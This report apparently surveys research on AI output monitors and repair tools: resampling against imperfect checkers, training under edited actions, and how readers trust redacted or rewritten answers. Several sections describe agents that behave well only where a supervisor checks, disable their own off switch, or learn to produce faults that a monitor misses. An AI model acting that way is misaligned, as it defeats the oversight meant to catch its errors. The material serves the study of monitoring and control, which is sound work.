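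The small increase from 100 to 112 assumes that every request is equally risky. If one request in ten is hard and produces a bad output 91% of the time, while the rest do so 1% of the time, the overall bad rate is still 10%. Blocking still leaves 1% of users with a bad answer, but unlimited redrawing raises that to about 5.2%. Easy requests pass almost immediately, while hard ones keep producing bad outputs until the monitor misses one or the model writes a good one. About half of the accepted answers to hard requests are bad. Allowing only one retry keeps the overall figure to about 1.7%.

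Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming. They had models write up to 200 solutions to each problem in a standard set and accepted the first one that passed a short list of tests. They then used a much longer list to find which accepted programs were wrong. The share of wrong programs among those accepted rose with more attempts. Most problems were either easy for a given model or very hard, so the later attempts went mainly to the hard ones.

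Redrawing could not raise a model's accuracy above the share of its passing programs that were correct. Weaker models had a lower share, and many of them could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o with any number of attempts. Stroebl and colleagues also calculated when to stop if wrong programs do harm. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared, even if computation was free, and when the harm was great enough, the best limit was zero.

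The size of the effect depends on the model and the checker. The share of wrong programs rose steeply for one Llama model and only gradually for some others, and the researchers could not identify why. Much of the difference between weak and strong models came from coding problems that had poor tests. The tests also never rejected a correct program, whereas a monitor for ordinary text would reject some good outputs. Still, the ceiling follows mathematically whenever a checker sometimes accepts bad outputs.

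### Meaning that no single passage carries

A monitor that checks passages one at a time cannot detect some faults, however accurately it judges each one. For example, if it accepts any text whose sentences are each true on their own, it must give the same verdict to two texts that contain the same sentences in a different order. If one text is honest and the other misleading, the monitor will be wrong about one of them.

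Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test from accounts that mislead by reordering true events. In their example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. A misleading version reports the same events in an order that suggests her outing with John provoked the violence. This reverses cause and effect and shifts the blame to Amy.

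More examples came from 1,303 accurate summaries of books and television episodes. A language model split each summary into events, and a program shuffled the events by a controlled amount. The model then wrote them as a continuous story in the new order. People who checked a sample found that nearly all the stories kept the original events but changed the overall meaning.

The researchers measured how well checkers separated the accurate summaries from the misleading ones, on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Four methods that check sentences or smaller claims scored between 50% and 57%. GPT-4o mini did best, at 64%, when it judged the whole text at once. It scored 50% when it checked one small claim at a time. Newer models may well do better on whole texts, but a better model can't fix a method that discards the order before checking.

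Zheng and colleagues also tried a method that checks the order of events as well as each fact, and it scored more than eight percentage points above existing claim-by-claim methods. This method addresses order, but other relations between sentences can also mislead. Deletion can remove the one sentence that kept the rest from overstating the case. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), which studies what happens to facts when several models discuss a news story, notes that losing caveats or counterevidence can make the surviving facts misleading even when many of them remain.

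A repair system can unintentionally make this worse if it keeps editing or regenerating until every passage passes, because it removes false sentences but leaves false impressions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, explains that a logically sound claim can still mislead because readers infer more than it states. The survey adds that splitting a text into separate claims may preserve its truth but lose those inferences. The problem is less serious for arithmetic. One financial checker in the survey accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the methods it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92. For most other text, a system needs to check the whole answer after making local repairs.

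### When the chosen action is not the one that takes effect

The discussion so far has assumed that the model doesn't change. But a monitor that edits outputs during training can affect what the model learns. The clearest theory of this effect comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers call the program being trained an agent and its scores rewards.

Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state s and its policy π gives a probability to each possible action a. The action leads to a reward and a new state. This description assumes that whatever the agent chooses is what happens. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, drop that assumption. Their Modified-Action Markov Decision Process adds a rule,

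P_A(a | π, s)

which is the probability that action a takes effect when the agent is in state s with policy π. The chosen and executed actions can then differ, for example because a supervisor steps in or a robot's motor is damaged. Constrained decoding fits this description exactly, since its ban on certain tokens is a rule of this kind.

How an agent responds to the rule depends on what its learning method tries to achieve. A pure reward maximiser looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

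E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

where γ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less. The rewards come from the executed actions, so a policy that avoids costly modifications scores higher. This gives the agent an incentive to avoid them, either by steering towards states where the supervisor intervenes less or by choosing actions that don't trigger an intervention.

Other methods learn the value of each action from the Bellman optimality equation:

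Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)]

Here Q(s, a) is the value of action a once it takes effect, and the last term is the value of the best action in the next state, s′. The rule P_A doesn't appear in the equation, so an agent that satisfies the equation behaves as though nobody will ever modify its actions. The agent keeps choosing an action that would earn a high reward if it took effect, even if a supervisor replaces that action nearly every time.

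Langlois and Everitt tested this in a small game. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, and one time in ten it ends up in the other place. It can then complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the scoring. Completing the task properly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates it. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a reward of −3.

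The study trained agents on the game with four learning methods. Q-learning uses the Bellman optimality equation. Virtual Sarsa estimates future reward from the actions its own policy would choose, and Empirical Sarsa estimates it from the actions that took effect. The fourth method, an evolution strategy, tries many policies and keeps those that earn more reward. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the game.

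| Method | Usually enters | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit; supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit; supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |
| The behaviour the designers wanted | Reality | Completes the task | Completes the task | 1.8 |

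Each method gave the same result in all 100 training runs. The evolution strategy earned the most reward because it found a policy that behaves well only where the supervisor checks. It found that policy by trial and error, without representing a supervisor that it could deceive. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa earned the least, but Langlois and Everitt argue that they may be preferable because their repeated attempts make the flaw in the scoring obvious. Those attempts also require the supervisor to keep checking indefinitely.

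Ignoring modifications isn't always safer. In a second game, an agent could disable its own off switch to avoid interruption. Agents trained with Q-learning or Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while those trained with the other two methods disabled it. In a third game, the agent could drink whisky that made many of its later actions random. The Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa agents drank it, and the others avoided it. A method that ignores a supervisor's changes will also ignore damage to the agent, unless the designer treats the damage as part of the environment.

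### How far this applies to language models

*Hindsight-Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) describes text generation in the standard way, as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and each action is the next token. In this framework, a monitor that blocks or replaces a token modifies an action.

What follows is inference. A repair tool often rewrites a whole passage after the model has finished it, which changes many past actions at once. Langlois and Everitt's proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a table with an entry for every combination of state and action, and an agent that tries each combination repeatedly. No language model could meet these conditions for every possible text.

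The learning method is also different. Developers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods, which make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Langlois and Everitt included one simple policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, in an extra experiment where the environment favoured whichever actions the agent chose least. The evolution strategy adapted and averaged 0.55. The Bellman-style methods averaged −0.46, and REINFORCE averaged −0.54 with a policy unlike any of the others. The researchers left a full explanation to future work, so their theory doesn't predict how a language model would respond to edits.

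Studies of policy gradients in games come closer. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, examined training in which software blocks forbidden moves, much as constrained decoding blocks tokens. Suppose an agent has four equally likely moves, the software blocks the third, and the agent picks the first and earns a reward of 1. The update to the four scores is

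(0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33)

The zero means the agent learns nothing about the blocked move. It doesn't learn to avoid the move, because it never gets a bad result from it.

When researchers removed the block on certain moves in a strategy game, the agent began making those moves again. On the smallest map, its average score fell from 40 to about 34. On the largest, it fell from 40 to about 17, and the agent selected an invalid unit roughly 150 times in a game of at most 200 steps. A language model trained only under constrained decoding might similarly go back to using banned words once the constraint is removed.

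Penalizing forbidden moves instead of blocking them worked on the smallest map if the penalty was small. On the three larger maps, agents trained this way scored 1 or less out of 40. Nearly all of them learned to stop selecting invalid units, but they rarely found any reward. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) shows that discouraging an action where it is invalid can also make the agent avoid it where it is valid. Similarly, a language model trained against using a word in harmful answers might also avoid it in medical advice.

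### Which text gets the credit

When a tool has changed an answer during training, the developer has to decide which version the score applies to. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists the main options for agents whose unsafe actions a safeguard replaces. Applied to a model that writes "240" and a tool that changes it to "180", they would work roughly like this:

| Text that receives the score | Score | What the training encourages |
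|---|---|---|
| The model's "240" | That of the repaired answer | Writing 240 again |
| The tool's "180" | That of the repaired answer | Writing 180 |
| The model's "240" | That of the repaired answer, minus a penalty | Avoiding edits |
| Both versions | A penalty for 240, full credit for 180 | Writing 180 and avoiding edits |

The top row describes the easiest mistake to make, because it happens whenever the training software doesn't record the edit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) points out that an agent trained this way "never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions", because the safeguard always turns them into safe ones. This is harmless while the safeguard is running and works perfectly. With a repair tool, the same kind of training would produce a model that depends on the tool.

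The training also loses information. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) analyses safeguards that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Many unsafe actions lead to the same safe action and earn the same reward, so the agent can't learn which of them was closer to acceptable. For example, if a tool changes 185, 240 and 5,000 to 180, the model gets the same score for each. A common remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, which steers the agent away from actions that trigger the safeguard. This works for a robot's movements, where distance is easy to measure, but the distance between a false sentence and a true one is much harder to define.

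A penalty for edits discourages whatever the monitor flags, which may not be the same as discouraging errors. Suppose each edit costs c points. A good answer that would otherwise score u loses f × c on average to false alarms. A flawed answer that would otherwise score v, with a fault the monitor detects at rate r, loses r × c. The training favours the flawed answer if

v − r × c > u − f × c

If the rest of the scoring rates the two equally, so that v = u, this is true whenever r is smaller than f. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, an answer with a fault that the monitor catches 90% of the time scores 0.88c below a good one. An answer with a fault that the monitor never catches scores 0.02c above a good one. Training would then reduce the first kind of fault and slightly encourage the second. Selection while the answer is being written has a similar effect on the mix of faults, but training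 makes the change permanent.

Scoring the finished answer without a penalty avoids this incentive but creates little pressure to write a good first draft. The backtracking method of Sel, Keshava and colleagues gave a clean answer and a good repair the same full point, which may be why the model's first drafts became only a little safer. They did not test whether the model had also learned to write faults that its critic missed.

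A developer could test for this by keeping a second monitor, or a group of human reviewers, out of the training. If the training monitor flags fewer and fewer passages while the independent check finds as many faults as before, the model has probably learned to avoid the edits rather than the faults. The independent check has to cover whole answers, including those the training monitor passed, because such faults would accumulate there.

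## Do people trust an answer that has been partly removed or rewritten?

A repair can make an answer more convincing without making it more accurate. Readers who trust a system expect it to help and are willing to rely on it when a mistake would have serious consequences. This attitude is warranted only to the extent that the system is reliable. Asking people how much they trust an answer measures only their attitude, so an experiment also needs to measure whether that trust is warranted.

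One option is to measure how well readers tell true statements from false ones. Let a be the share of true statements that a reader accepts and b the share of false ones. If half of the statements are true, the share of correct judgments is

(a + 1 − b) / 2

Suppose half the statements in an answer are correct, and an edit smooths the wording. The reader now accepts 90% of the correct statements, up from 80%, and 60% of the incorrect ones, up from 50%. The reader trusts the answer more but still judges only 65% of the statements correctly.

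### Hiding errors or pointing them out

In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) measured trust and judgment with 148 IBM employees. Each participant played a journalist preparing biographies of little-known people. ChatGPT had written the biographies, and human checkers had marked 43% of the facts in them as wrong. Participants read four biographies in one of five formats and could open each person's Wikipedia page. After each biography, they judged whether a statement about the person was correct.

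The formats treated the wrong facts differently. In one example sentence, "He studied architecture before moving to Paris in 1950", the details of the move are doubtful. The removal format shortened the sentence to "He studied architecture [..]". In the vague format, he moved to another country in the 1950s.

| Format | Trust in the system (1–5) | Rated correctness (1–5) | Statements judged correctly |
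|---|---|---|---|
| Original text, no marks | 3.22 | 3.15 | 78% |
| Wrong facts highlighted in orange | 3.23 | 2.78 | 66% |
| Right facts highlighted in blue | 3.31 | 3.17 | 78% |
| Wrong facts removed, leaving "[..]" | 3.87 | 3.77 | 86% |
| Wrong facts made vague | 3.87 | 3.78 | 90% |

Participants trusted the removal and vagueness formats significantly more than the other three. Answers in these two formats were more correct, and participants rated them as such. Ratings of relevance, conciseness, completeness and coherence did not differ significantly between formats, although removal had the lowest average for completeness. Do and Geyer suggest that participants may not have missed the deleted facts because they had never heard of the people in the biographies. Missing facts might bother readers more when they know the subject.

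Participants made the most mistakes when orange highlights marked every error. Their judgments were significantly less accurate than with removal or vagueness, though no format differed significantly from the unmarked text. The highlights didn't lead participants to check more, either. They opened the Wikipedia page for 37% of the highlighted biographies and 56% to 60% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Some participants may have mistaken the orange for emphasis, but the data can't confirm this.

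The extra trust was warranted here because human checkers had identified the errors and the researchers had corrected the vague sentences by hand. An automatic monitor would do worse. The verifier that Mulakkayala and colleagues tested flagged 86% of unsupported claims and 27% of supported ones. At those rates, removing the flagged claims from a biography with 15 wrong claims and 19 right ones would leave about two wrong and 14 right. That is much better than the original, but one in eight of the remaining claims would be wrong and five right ones would be missing. A reader who took the gaps as proof that somebody had checked the rest would trust the answer too much.

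### Why coloured answers did better in another study

*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this result. Its two experiments had 104 IBM employees each, 208 in all. The best-liked design gave every phrase a coloured background, from red for text that conflicted with a source document to green for text that matched it. On a seven-point scale, average trust rose from 2.63 without colours to 3.31 with them in the first experiment, and from 2.75 to 3.67 in the second. Colouring only the doubtful phrases also raised trust, to 3.22 and 3.38, whereas similar highlighting made almost no difference in Do and Geyer's experiment.

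The two studies asked participants to compare different things:

| | Removal experiment | Colouring experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Formats each person saw | One | Seven |
| Plain answer | Shown to a separate group | Shown to everyone, always first |
| Source document | Behind a link | On the screen |
| Errors removed in any format | Yes | No |
| Main task | Judge statements about people | Rate displays of one answer |

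The participants who preferred colours had never seen a version without the errors, so their preference doesn't show that colouring is better than removal. They also rated the plain text before learning about factuality scores, then saw the same text six more times with marks on it. They may have guessed that the marks were supposed to help. In Do and Geyer's experiment, people who saw highlights had no plain version to compare them with.

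The colours did not make the text more accurate, and in the first experiment about half of the answer was wrong in every version. But the question was about trust in the AI system, and a system that marks its errors correctly is more useful than one that doesn't. The changes in trust were also sensible. Once the marks revealed the errors, trust fell among the few participants who had initially rated the answer as accurate (17 in the first experiment and 13 in the second) and rose among those who had already doubted it. Do and colleagues describe this comparison as exploratory. The researchers also prepared the scores themselves or calculated them from a known correct answer, so the experiments don't show what happens when the colours are wrong.

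More detailed marking didn't always help. In the second experiment, participants gave an answer with a number attached to every term an average rating of 3.57 out of seven for ease of checking, compared with 4.81 for the plain text.

### Partial answers that look complete

Vagueness can also hide true information. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, studied how people react when a model holds back part of an answer for safety. They recruited 480 people in the United States, who gave 3,840 sets of ratings. Participants read a neutral request, such as one for classic jokes, together with a motive to imagine. The motive was either innocent, such as compiling a light-hearted book, or harmful, such as adapting the jokes to offend people. They then rated one of five kinds of response:

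- a flat refusal;
- a refusal with a reason;
- a refusal that offered related information;
- partial compliance, which gave general information and left out the specifics without mentioning that anything was missing;
- a full answer.

Participants liked full answers best, even when they imagined a harmful motive. Every other response lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction relative to a full answer, but partial compliance lowered them less than half as much as a flat refusal did. The other two refusals fell in between. The imagined motive had very little effect on its own, and whether the response matched participants' expectations mattered most.

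Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance but say it creates "an illusion of compliance", which they compare to the vagueness people use to be polite. This illusion may be harmless when the subject is jokes, but it could be dangerous if the user needs the missing part. Suppose someone asks which cleaning products they must never mix, and a filter removes the product names but keeps the advice to open a window. The answer is still pleasant and true, so the user may not realise that the most important part is missing. A flat refusal would annoy them more but would make it clear that they had to look elsewhere.

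The study can't show how often people would be misled in this way, because participants were playing a role, saw one exchange at a time and didn't have to act on the answer. Their ratings are also a poor guide to whether a response was appropriate, since they preferred full compliance with harmful requests to any refusal. Readers had good reason to trust the vague biographies in Do and Geyer's experiment more, because those biographies left out false details. Partial compliance leaves out details that may be true, so a reader would be wrong to take the answer as complete.

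Partial compliance was rare among the nine models that Zheng and colleagues tested, and the scoring models that developers use in training often ranked it lowest. A repair tool could still produce it by accident, by deleting the risky details from a full answer and rewriting the rest so that the gaps don't show.

### When readers notice a contradiction

Readers do notice some bad repairs. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 16 people thought aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. These participants treated contradictions as a sign that a response was unreliable. In a later experiment, 308 people answered difficult questions with help from a fictional model. Adding an explanation made people rely more on the model's answers, including the wrong ones. But if the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted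 itself, people relied on that answer less than if the explanation was consistent or there was none.

The contradictions occurred naturally in text from ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search service, and were not assigned at random, so the explanations containing them may have differed from the others in other ways. The result still suggests that a careless repair that leaves a contradiction can lower trust. For example, a party planner who reads "The hall holds 180 people. All 210 guests will fit" has a good chance of noticing the problem.

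That loss of trust is useful because the second sentence is false. A developer who chose a repair method only by user ratings might pick one that hides contradictions over one that corrects the stale claims that cause them.

Links to sources made people rely more on Theta's right answers and less on its wrong ones, while explanations increased reliance on both. This is a reason to attach the venue's record to a corrected capacity figure, although the experiment did not include corrections.

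### What a visible gap suggests

A placeholder shows readers that something is missing, but they may guess wrongly about why. The best evidence comes from *Classified or Coverup?*, a 2014 study of government documents by Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues. They questioned 2,524 people about TWA Flight 800, an airliner that exploded near New York in 1996, killing all 230 people on board. Investigators concluded that fuel vapour in a tank had ignited. According to a conspiracy theory, the US Navy accidentally shot the plane down and the government covered it up.

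All participants read a short account of both explanations. One group then read three documents that supported the official explanation. A second group read the same documents with black boxes added over blank space, so that they looked redacted but contained the same information. A third group read old recipes.

| What participants read | Average belief in the conspiracy (1–6) | Share who leaned towards it |
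|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 2.60 | 26% |
| Documents with black boxes | 2.52 | 24% |
| The same documents without boxes | 2.32 | 18% |

The clean documents reduced belief in the conspiracy by 0.28 points compared with the recipes. The documents with boxes reduced it by only 0.08 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The two groups spent almost the same time reading, so the boxes don't seem to have put people off the documents. In a second experiment, Nyhan and colleagues added a note explaining that the redactions protected aviation safety and national security. Belief was still higher with the boxes than without them, although both versions now reduced it compared with the recipes.

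The same thing plausibly happens with AI answers. Readers who see a gap may look for a reason, and the reason they settle on can affect how they judge the remaining text. A standard explanation may not fully remove their suspicion.

The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to chatbot answers. Participants had just read about an alleged cover-up, and the documents came from the government accused of it. Few people would suspect a cover-up if an answer left out the capacity of a hall. The researchers also measured beliefs about the crash, not trust in the documents. In Do and Geyer's experiment, the "[..]" marks appeared in answers that people trusted more than the originals, but those participants had less reason to think someone was hiding the truth. The suspicion that Nyhan and colleagues describe seems more likely when a chatbot removes text about its own maker or a political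 scandal.

Neither study compared marked and unmarked deletions of the same text, so it is unclear how much the mark itself reduces trust.

### The cost of showing text all at once

Holding text back for checking may also change how people judge it. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied this on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. When a model had recently answered the same question, the site chose at random between showing the stored answer, to save money, and having the model write a new one. New answers appeared word by word and took a median of 4.3 seconds, while stored ones appeared in full in about 0.3 seconds.

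Visitors preferred answers they could watch appear. For 265 texts, they cast decisive votes on both a version that streamed onto the screen and one that appeared all at once. These texts won 57% of the votes when streamed and 29% when shown at once. Visitors were also more likely to call the instant version superficial (by 12 percentage points) or incorrect (by 7 points), although the words were identical.

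Part of the drop in thumbs-up came from the contrast with another answer that was still streaming. When both answers were stored, visitors still gave them fewer thumbs-up than streamed answers, but the drop was about half as large.

If a system holds an answer back until a monitor has read all of it, the text also appears in one block, but after a wait. The stored answers on compar:IA appeared almost immediately, so the penalty for a held-back answer might be different. Chen and colleagues describe another group's laboratory experiment in which people rated answers as more thoughtful when the first word took nine seconds to appear instead of two. Nobody has tested a long wait followed by a complete block of text.

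Longer waits also discourage follow-up questions. In 324,029 conversations on the same site, slower streamed answers won about as many votes as faster ones, but each doubling of the wait reduced the chance of a follow-up question by about 1.3 percentage points, from an average of 23%. Most of that loss came from the slowest fifth of conversations. A short buffer should therefore do little harm. The longest one in the CARE tests added about 2.4 seconds. Adding that to a typical 20-second answer would reduce the chance of a follow-up by roughly 0.2 percentage points if the average effect applied.

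One way to avoid the penalty is to release checked text at reading speed. Chen and colleagues suggest testing whether this helps readers or "only raises their opinion" of the answer. The delay is useful if people understand slowly appearing text better, but if they just assume that more work went into it, they will trust the answer more without good reason.

### Switched models and withdrawn answers

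Some systems respond to a flag by handing the conversation to another model. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's safety system for ChatGPT could automatically switch to a reasoning model when a chat turned to a sensitive subject, especially emotional distress. Some users objected that the switch interrupted their conversations and took away the model they preferred to talk to about their feelings. A switch can therefore upset people even when the new model gives a safer answer, because they may care about who seems to be talking to them as well as what the text says.

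The ChatGPT case is one of 30 changes to AI companions in the study, which also covers services that shut down completely. In 20 cases, including this one, the company had not adequately explained the change beforehand. The study generally included a change only if users had reacted badly, so the list can't show how common such reactions are. The study also cites an experiment in which warning people before an AI interaction ended reduced their feelings of loss. A chatbot often can't give much warning of a safety switch, but it can identify the new model when the switch happens, as Anthropic's apps do.

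None of these studies tested an answer that disappears after the user has started reading it. Unlike the reader of a redacted document, this user has already seen the missing text. Someone who has read that a hall holds 240 people may remember the figure without learning that it was wrong. They might also assume that the answer was true but forbidden. A short statement that the figure was incorrect would address both problems, but a general notice that the answer is unavailable would not.

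### Whether to tell users about each edit

The main argument for telling users about a repair is that repairs can fail. A planner who sees a notice that the system changed a hall's capacity from 240 to 180 has a reason to recheck the advice about a second room. A planner who has the venue's contract could also point out that 240 was right, which matters because monitors often flag correct claims. Users also need to know when the system has withheld something, since otherwise they may not look for it elsewhere.

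However, users may ignore or misunderstand the notices. In Do and Geyer's experiment, people made their worst judgments when the errors were highlighted, and they didn't check the source more often. The paper also cites a study in which users were confused when an AI system highlighted its own likely mistakes, and felt that it shouldn't have shown those mistakes at all. Frequent notices make an answer harder to read, and vague ones can arouse suspicion. If the system has removed a private detail, even the position of the gap may help someone guess it.

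However, the evidence against highlighting errors applies less to announcing corrections. Readers have to decide what to do about a highlighted error because it is still in the answer, but when the figure has already been corrected, the notice only has to explain the change. None of these experiments compared announced corrections with silent ones.

Do and Geyer suggest a compromise in which hidden text appears when the user moves the mouse over the gap. This would work for a factual error, but not for private or dangerous text. The amount of detail should probably depend on the edit:

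| Edit | What the user could see |
|---|---|
| Corrected fact that affects a decision | The new figure, its source and a way to view the old one |
| Safety details withheld | A statement that the answer is incomplete, and where to get help |
| Private detail removed | A general note about privacy, without the detail |
| Rude word removed | No notice |
| Different model takes over | The new model's name and a brief reason |

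To fairly test notices that part of an answer was removed or rewritten, researchers would need repairs from a real monitor, including its mistakes. One group would see the answers with notices and another would see the same answers without them, and both groups would judge a mix of true and false statements. The notices help if they lower acceptance of false statements more than acceptance of true ones, since a notice that only makes people more suspicious would lower both.
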